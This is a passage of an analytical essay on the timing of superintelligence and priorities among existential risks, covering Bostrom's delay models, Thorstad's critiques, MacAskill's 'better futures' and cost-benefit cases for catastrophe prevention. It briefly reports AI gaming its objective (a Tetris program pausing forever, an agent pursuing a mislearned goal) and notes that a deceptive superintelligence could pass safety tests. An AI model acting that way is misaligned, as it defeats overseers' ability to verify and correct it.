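Delay would still do considerable harm. Kuruc and Manley point out that ageing causes most death and chronic disease even in the least developed regions, and they think research on slowing it gets too little money. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* estimates that a 60-million-dollar trial of the diabetes drug metformin could save 250 million people, at 24 cents each. That estimate assumes that metformin slows ageing, which the trial is meant to test. The paper also sensibly argues that work on ageing and work on existential risk are complementary. A metformin trial could not cause human extinction, so nobody has to choose between the trial and human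 survival. The hard choice concerns technologies such as superintelligence, which might cure ageing quickly but might also cause extinction.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated a far larger loss from delay by including people who do not exist yet. An advanced civilisation could support worthwhile lives with the energy of stars that now shine on empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that computers built around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. These figures give 10^38 minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster prevents about 10^29 lives.

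For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, his more cautious estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star. On that estimate, each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. If the colonised future lasted a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total value, about as much as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom wrote, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that authors now mostly use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, rather than from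 expanding late.

The conclusion depends on giving future lives nearly the same weight as present ones. Bostrom thought it could still hold with some discounting of the future, but at a steady discount of even 1 per cent a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay instead of 10 million.

The argument also doesn't show that waiting is safe. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI combine to about 9 per cent per century, or roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If he is right, a ten-year pause would expose humanity to about one percentage point of risk from those dangers. For someone who counts all future lives equally, this exposure is the main drawback of a pause, and the lost time hardly matters.

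On a person-affecting view, the 10^29 people who never come to exist lose nothing. Extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each person now alive, a loss Bostrom placed in the same range as other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive could survive to share in the colonised future, perhaps for billions of subjective years. That would require humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they die. Bostrom therefore wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

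### The break-even risk for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the harm of delay against the risk of haste numerically. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for another paper.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

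(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The break-even risk, *x*, is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, the average person could still expect 140 years.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The first two results in the table are Bostrom's, and the others use his method with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Break-even risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
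| Superintelligence adds only 20 years | 33% |
| It has a one-in-ten chance of giving 1,400 years, and otherwise adds nothing | 77% |
| Ordinary medicine would give people 400 years anyway | 71% |
| 1,400 years with it, but each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |

The last row shows how much the case depends on valuing the distant future. Someone who cares less about the year 3000 than about next year has much less to gain from a gamble now.

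### If waiting makes the launch safer

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Researchers could use a delay to make the system safer, although some people would die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of a launch today, *r* the rate at which safety work lowers that risk, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. In Bostrom's model, the wait that gives existing people the most expected years is

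*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the result is negative, the best time is now. The next table shows the average number of years a person now alive could expect to live, given his values for the death rates (1/40 and 1/1,400) and an assumed risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Wait | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 | 700 | 280 |
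| 5 years | 1,094 | 875 | 657 |
| 10 years | 1,023 | 909 | 795 |
| 20 years | 844 | 813 | 782 |

The best waits are about eight months, nine years and fourteen years. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, a year's work lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the launch, so the delay also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about two points. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the first year's work lowers the risk by five points, which easily justifies waiting.

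*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates the best wait for other rates of safety progress. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is about four years if the risk halves every year, and less than two if it falls by 90 per cent a year, because the safety work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, an immediate launch is best in the model, since people would die waiting for very little extra safety.

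These waits are short largely because Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which makes the average remaining life 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's people, so his model overstates deaths over the next few years about threefold. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent and a starting risk of 20 per cent, his formula gives a best wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but Bostrom's model still understates the case for a moderate delay.

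The best wait is even longer for someone who cares only whether humanity survives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the other existential dangers that build up during the wait. In such a model, waiting makes sense as long as it improves the chance of a safe launch faster than the other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until then. Suppose those dangers amount to 0.1 per cent a year and a safe superintelligence would end them. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is below 1 per cent.

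Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. Spreading safety techniques therefore may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that makes a launch somewhat safer could persuade a developer to go ahead years earlier.

### Fast development and a late pause

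In one case from Bostrom's later models, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the best wait before launching superintelligence from about nine years to eleven. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to about seven years. It rises to about eight if people also dislike gambling with their lives as much as health studies suggest. A launch after eight years would still have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

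He then separates the time before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use its help. In his main scenarios, the first three and a half months of a pause lower the risk by about 30 per cent, and the following year lowers it by another quarter. Progress then slows, so a pause of about 1.3 years is often best. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause.

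The advice depends on those rates, which are guesses. Safety researchers might learn little from a system that hides its faults, or they might need theoretical work that takes decades. Bostrom also models imperfect safety tests, where developers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. The tests help only if a dangerous system is more likely to fail them than a safe one, which might not be true of a deceptive superintelligence.

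Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. It might drive work underground, let better chips accumulate, and make progress explosive once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days resembles the late pauses Bostrom favours, but is shorter than most of them.

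### What Bostrom's critics object to

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but some of the results fit Haggstrom's reading. In one scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, and the risk starts at 50 per cent. If they could go faster, the best course in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

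A commenter on LessWrong objected that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration anyway. Existing people want more than long lives for themselves. They may also want their children to be happy, or the world to continue after they die. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately.

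That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but not to act on it alone. The 29-year result suggests that someone who gives even modest weight to future generations would accept a longer wait.

An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that killed 96 of every 100 people and gave the other four 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. A gamble that gives everyone the same chance is fairer, but most people have not agreed to take it.

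People's interests also differ. Old, sick or poor people generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A later launch could be fairer if everyone is entitled to about seventy good years and gains little from more, because an early launch would then mainly endanger the young. He rejects that view because old age might no longer bring illness and decline. He is probably right that healthy 80-year-olds would want to keep living, but a healthy 20-year-old could reasonably refuse to risk the next fifty years for their sake.

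### How much risk is growth worth?

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a planner should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

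In an example with figures like those Jones uses, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year adds 10 per cent to consumption but brings an expected loss of 1 per cent of the value of life. The planner should therefore continue for now and stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

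| Risk aversion | Years of use before stopping | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with a risk aversion of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a more than fiftyfold rise in consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, so no amount of wealth would justify an extinction risk above about 14 per cent.

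*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same dividing line in a model where extinction risk grows with the economy. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little of this risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and faster growth makes it accept more still.

As Bostrom points out, Jones's planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on AI curing disease and ageing rather than on it making people richer.

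### Could faster growth make people safer?

Jones's planner faces a danger that lasts as long as people use the technology, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper "Existential Risk and Growth", which he later revised with Philip Trammell, describes a danger that might pass. In the model, humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

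*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains why this could favour acceleration even if growth makes each year more dangerous. Acceleration lowers the total risk only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Suppose the period normally lasts 100 years, with a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, for a total risk of about 18 per cent. Getting through it in 50 years at the same yearly risk cuts the total to less than 10 per cent. If going twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, the total stays at about 18 per cent, and if it triples the yearly risk, the total rises to 26 per cent.

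The argument for haste is stronger for dangers that persist, such as large nuclear arsenals in a world without reliable peace. It is weaker for one-off dangers, which include much of what people fear from superintelligence. If an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, doing it ten years earlier does not reduce that chance, and may increase it by leaving less time to prepare.

Richer societies also need a way to turn their wealth into protection. Countries tend to spend more on health as they grow richer, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes models in which societies increasingly favour safety over growth as consistent with the data. But health care mostly benefits the buyer, whereas protection against extinction is a public good, so a rich world could keep spending too little on it. The dangerous period might then last much longer than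 these models predict.

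## Which risks should come first

Even if people were willing to spend much more on protection, they would still have to decide which dangers to tackle first. The usual answer has changed a great deal since 2002.

### How the rankings changed

Bostrom listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability, and offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third was that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. He reasoned that advanced civilisations might run so many simulations of their past that most minds like ours would be simulated. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, engineered disease fifth, and asteroids near the bottom.

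The table shows how later estimates ranked the four risks other than the simulation. The 2008 column comes from a survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a conference in Oxford. The last column gives the experts' median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Danger | Bostrom, 2002 | Oxford conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Tournament experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1st | Joint 1st | No separate figure | No separate figure |
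| Nuclear war | 2nd | 4th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Artificial intelligence | 3rd | Joint 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Engineered disease | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

The comparison is rough because Ord ranked existential catastrophes in general, while the other columns cover only extinction. The columns are also not independent, since Ord worked at Bostrom's institute and many of the tournament's experts belonged to the same movement. Most of the superforecasters did not belong to it, and they also put AI first but placed nuclear war above engineered disease.

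More recent work has kept AI near the top of the list. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, concentrate on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, partly because they think governments can reduce those risks cheaply. Their estimate of the existential risk from AI is close to Ord's 10 per cent. The AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 found that AI researchers were more worried than a year earlier, but it asked only about AI, so its results can't be used to rank AI against other dangers.

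Nanotechnology fell down the list of risks mainly because the expected machines did not arrive. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler could never work, because its "fingers" would be too thick to handle single atoms and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler disagreed, but most research money went into new materials, electronics and medicines instead of assemblers. Drexler also came to believe that factories would not need free-roaming replicators, which made an accident seem less likely. A self-copying robot could still be dangerous, and nanotechnology could move back up the list if AI greatly speeds up engineering.

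AI became a higher priority because researchers could watch it improve. According to Shulman and Thornley, the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months since around 2010, much faster than before. Progress also surprised forecasters. In August 2021 they predicted the best AI results on four tests for the following June, and two of the results fell outside their 90 per cent confidence ranges.

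Researchers also found small examples of the failure that Bostrom had feared. One program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Neither program was dangerous, but before such experiments the worry about faulty goals had been almost entirely theoretical.

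Ord's figure for AI combined a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrived. The first number now looks low. Raising it to 90 per cent and keeping the second at 20 per cent would give 18 per cent. But the second number may have changed too, since people now know more about how these systems fail and more governments are paying attention.

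### Scale, neglect and tractability

Probability alone is not enough to decide where to spend money. Bostrom thought a shutdown of the simulation we might be living in was more likely than a disaster with superintelligence, but hardly anyone has a plan for preventing a shutdown. People who set priorities therefore usually ask three things about a problem: how much good solving it would do (scale), how little others are already doing (neglect), and how much progress extra work would bring (tractability).

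These combine into a simple formula. Let *S* be the good that solving the whole problem would do, *M* the amount people already spend on it, and *T* the percentage of the problem that disappears when spending rises by 1 per cent. The good that an extra dollar does is then roughly

*S* × *T* / *M*.

Spending is in the denominator because the first researchers in a field usually take the most promising projects.

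A rough comparison of engineered disease and AI is possible using slightly dated American government figures. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for 88.2 billion dollars over five years to prepare for pandemics, or about 17.6 billion a year, though this was a request and not actual spending. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced 20 million dollars in grants for AI safety research. If Ord's estimates measure the scale of each problem and both are equally tractable, an extra dollar would do about 2,900 times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic preparation.

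That number is far too high, because companies and charities pay for most AI safety research. If total spending were a billion dollars a year, the advantage would shrink to a factor of about 60. Low tractability could remove the rest. Doctors know that vaccines and masks work, but nobody knows whether current research could make a superintelligence safe. If Yudkowsky is right that today's methods cannot, *T* is close to zero for much of that research, and the money would do more good if it were spent on disease or on negotiating a halt.

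Asteroids show how a small risk can deserve early attention. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous ones. By 2011 NASA reported that they had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, and none of these was on course to hit Earth in the near future. The search cost little and ruled out most of the threat from the largest asteroids, so spending more on it now would achieve much less.

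### Is preventing extinction worth an astronomical amount?

Many longtermists think reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than reducing poverty or ordinary disease, especially if the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high risk weakens the case for this priority.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

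*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four centuries of life if the existential risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of all later ones, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and these add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

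*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the same risk returns every century, the value of halving it this century doesn't depend on how large it is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is ten times as likely to save humanity as halving a 2 per cent risk, but the future it saves is worth only a tenth as much, because later centuries are also ten times as dangerous. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain just one century's worth of value.

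The pessimist's case gets weaker if we cut each risk by the same number of percentage points instead of halving it. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2 per cent. Someone might consider this comparison fairer because a small risk is easier to halve than a large one.

The model's assumption about growth is pessimistic, since later centuries may contain more people with better lives. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Lasting protection helps less than one might expect. If value stays constant, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century.

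Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the conclusion that reducing existential risk has astronomical value is to assume a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls very low and stays there. The table assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century during that period and gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
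|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

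Such a drop in risk might happen if humanity became wise enough to handle its own technology, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped. Ord has developed this idea by describing virtues that a whole civilisation might acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how these changes would cut the risk by the enormous factor required. The world has roughly six times as many people as China or India, and about 25 times as many as the United States. Perfect unity would therefore increase the number of people each country cares about only by those factors, which would help but would not be enough.

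He also has doubts about Aschenbrenner's economic argument. In its model, consumption is the source of the danger, but most of the feared dangers come from technology itself, and safety research can create new ones. For example, a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Thorstad's argument is incomplete because it doesn't address the reason many transhumanists would give first, that a safe superintelligence could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. It would also be strange to fear AI above all else yet be confident that its arrival won't affect later risks.

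Cutting risk now can be very valuable even if the risk probably won't fall later. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent a century forever, and a 10 per cent chance that it drops to 0.01 per cent a century after this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries of life, some 200 times what the simple model gives. Nearly all of that value comes from the small chance of a long future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about yearly risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 per cent, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought that at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally credible, humanity can expect to last about 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. That is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to the lower estimate than to the higher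 one.

Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors makes the value of reducing existential risk far lower than the leading estimates. He may be right, but the value can still be large. Even in his simplest model, a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of a century of human life. His result matters most for projects with a tiny effect. Reducing the risk by one part in a trillion gains a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

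### Survival or a better future

A different challenge comes from people who care about the distant future as much as Bostrom does. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a future worth almost nothing, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity survives. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), a supplement to the same series, treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of survival multiplied by the future's value if humanity survives.

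MacAskill illustrates this with numbers close to his own views. He supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and that the future, if it does survive, would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best would achieve as much as eliminating extinction risk entirely.

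The factor of 36 depends on how much better a future could be than ordinary ideas of utopia. MacAskill thinks a world without poverty, war or pollution might still fall far short of the best possible future. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as possible, and expects survivors to build it, might put the quality of the future at 90 per cent of the best possible. With the same 80 per cent chance of survival, preventing extinction would then be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future.

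People can't simply choose to gain the 72 points, either. MacAskill admits that tractability is the best argument against his view, and he claims only that improving the future belongs "in the same ballpark" as survival. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power and deciding carefully what rights digital minds should have. He would rather reach what he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people can still work out where to go next, than have people commit to one ideal society now. Much of the work needed to reach viatopia is also needed for survival, particularly the work on AI.

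The two aims can conflict, however, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok with an example of this. In its example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent forever. The expected value of the future is therefore higher without the government (99 per cent of what it could be) than with it (95 per cent). Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding existential disaster counts.

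The example depends on the word "forever". If people might later loosen the government's control, the loss is smaller. If we ignore the temporary harm, the world government becomes the better choice when the chance that the damage lasts is less than one in five.

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all eventually approach the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that powerful people may never learn what is good, or may not care if they do. Different groups could also divide up space, with some creating wonderful societies and others not, so that the overall result fell somewhere in between. This seems more likely than complete success or failure. A reader of *Against Maxipok* defends the principle by noting that Bostrom called it a rule of thumb "at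 best", and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. That is a reasonable defence of what Bostrom wrote, but it concedes that survival need not always come first.

### Preventing vast suffering

Some people think the worst futures matter more than the best ones, and want to prioritize preventing "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill accepts that these might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how much anyone can do about them.

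An s-risk can arise without anyone wanting suffering. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which have lived in cramped sheds, yet few customers wish the animals harm. If digital minds can suffer and are cheap to copy, companies might create far more of them than there are farm animals, with no law to protect these minds. A cruel dictator with a superintelligence, or rivals who threatened to torture each other's digital populations, could cause even worse suffering.

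*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a troubling consequence of one way of valuing such futures. Many people feel that a happy world of a hundred billion people would be nearly as good as any future could be, but that a hell ten times as large would be about ten times as bad. Around 10²² star systems are within reach. If value is limited in this way but badness keeps growing with scale, then a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills them all with suffering would make humanity's survival bad on balance. The essay presents this as a problem for that view of value, not as advice. The example is also a reason not to let a tiny probability that nobody can estimate settle the question, which applies equally to arguments for astronomical benefits.

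The practical case for working on s-risks does not depend on such numbers. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on these choices thought the future would probably be good, but was more confident in the value of improving it than in the value of preserving it. Someone with that doubt should look for work that helps whether the future is good or bad, such as making AI safe or deciding how to treat digital minds before companies create billions of them. Worldwide surveillance is a bad choice for them because, although it could prevent extinction, it could also help a cruel government last.

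### Ordinary reasons for spending more

A government can justify spending more to prevent catastrophes without resolving any of these disputes. Shulman and Thornley make the case with the method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They count only the deaths a disaster would cause and leave out the future generations who would never be born.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's figures for AI and engineered disease, and his 5 per cent estimate for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17 per cent chance of one within a century, or about 1.85 per cent within a decade. By their estimate, an American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

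They propose a programme that includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in waste water, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine.
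2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
3. At 7 million dollars a life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and each year's delay reduces its value by 7 per cent, it is worth 646 billion dollars today.

The programme passes the test even on these cautious assumptions. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the programme would be worth funding for their sake alone. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value for each life and an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

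The weakest number is the reduction in risk, which is a judgement and not a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a thirtieth of the estimated risk, but if the real risk is a tenth of the estimate, as some of Thorstad's criticisms would suggest, the programme would have to remove a third of it. The estimate also assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, which is close to the worst result in the 2022 famine study. Without nuclear war, the estimated risk would still be about 1.35 per cent per decade.

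The case for the programme's disease measures hardly depends on these forecasts. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars. If a pandemic of that size happens about once a century, reducing the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the proposed measures would cost. Disease accounts for over nine-tenths of the budget that Shulman and Thornley add up, even though Ord thinks AI is three times as dangerous. This is because factories and monitoring stations cost more than research.

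Economists disagree about how much is worth spending to reduce existential risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at about 10 million dollars. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth 100,000 dollars a person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

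One per cent of American GDP is about 300 billion dollars a year. Shulman and Thornley's budget allows up to 10 billion for AI over a decade, about 300 times less per year. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley priced a list of projects, whereas Jones asked what safety would be worth if people could buy it. There are too few researchers to usefully spend 300 billion dollars on safety next year. But a society can also reduce risk by giving something up. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up 4 per cent of GDP to fight Covid-19, mostly through lost economic activity, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent. Slowing AI development would be a similar sacrifice. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

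Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign only for policies that pass this ordinary test, which is based on what the present generation wants. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They also claim that policies that pass the test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as that government's policies would. This claim is less certain, because the only reliable protection against superintelligence may be to halt its development for decades. The present generation might then lose cures and wealth that it values more than a small reduction in risk, so the halt could fail the test.

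### Do distant dangers crowd out present harms?

Critics often say that attention to extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

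Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear drives out another in the reader's mind. We can learn less from it about institutions. A person can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a parliament has limited time, and a charity cannot give the same million dollars to two causes. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

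The critics' better argument is about money and power. An article in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the warnings about it, and suggests that a hypothetical threat demands less sacrifice from them than the harms they are causing now. Cremer and Kemp add that billionaires and millionaires provide much of the funding for existential risk research and often advise the field. Both points are reasons to check who benefits from a proposal, but neither shows that the danger is unreal. The first is also somewhat weaker now, because the rules that Amodei proposed in November would impose delays and compulsory tests on his own company. Those rules could burden smaller rivals more heavily, however, so his support does not prove that his motives are unselfish.

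Warning people about extinction may not be the best way to get them to act on the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a professional interest in persuasion, but their result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that nearer harms worry people more. A campaigner who cares mostly about extinction might therefore start with present harms, especially where the same remedy, such as independent testing, would help with both.

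### Who should decide?

Experts in disease or computing have no special authority to set priorities if those priorities depend on how much future people matter, what makes a life good and how much risk is tolerable. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group should not make these choices for everyone. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and its best-known writers lean towards utilitarianism, which most philosophers reject. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study public opinion and to let more people judge which risks are worth taking, through deliberation as well as surveys.

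If more people helped set the priorities, extinction might rank lower, as it did among the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' survey. But quick survey answers are a poor guide to what people would want after thinking about it. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence from opposing experts and discuss it for several weekends, would give a better answer. It would still leave out people in other countries and everyone not yet born, who would bear much of the risk. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, although Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

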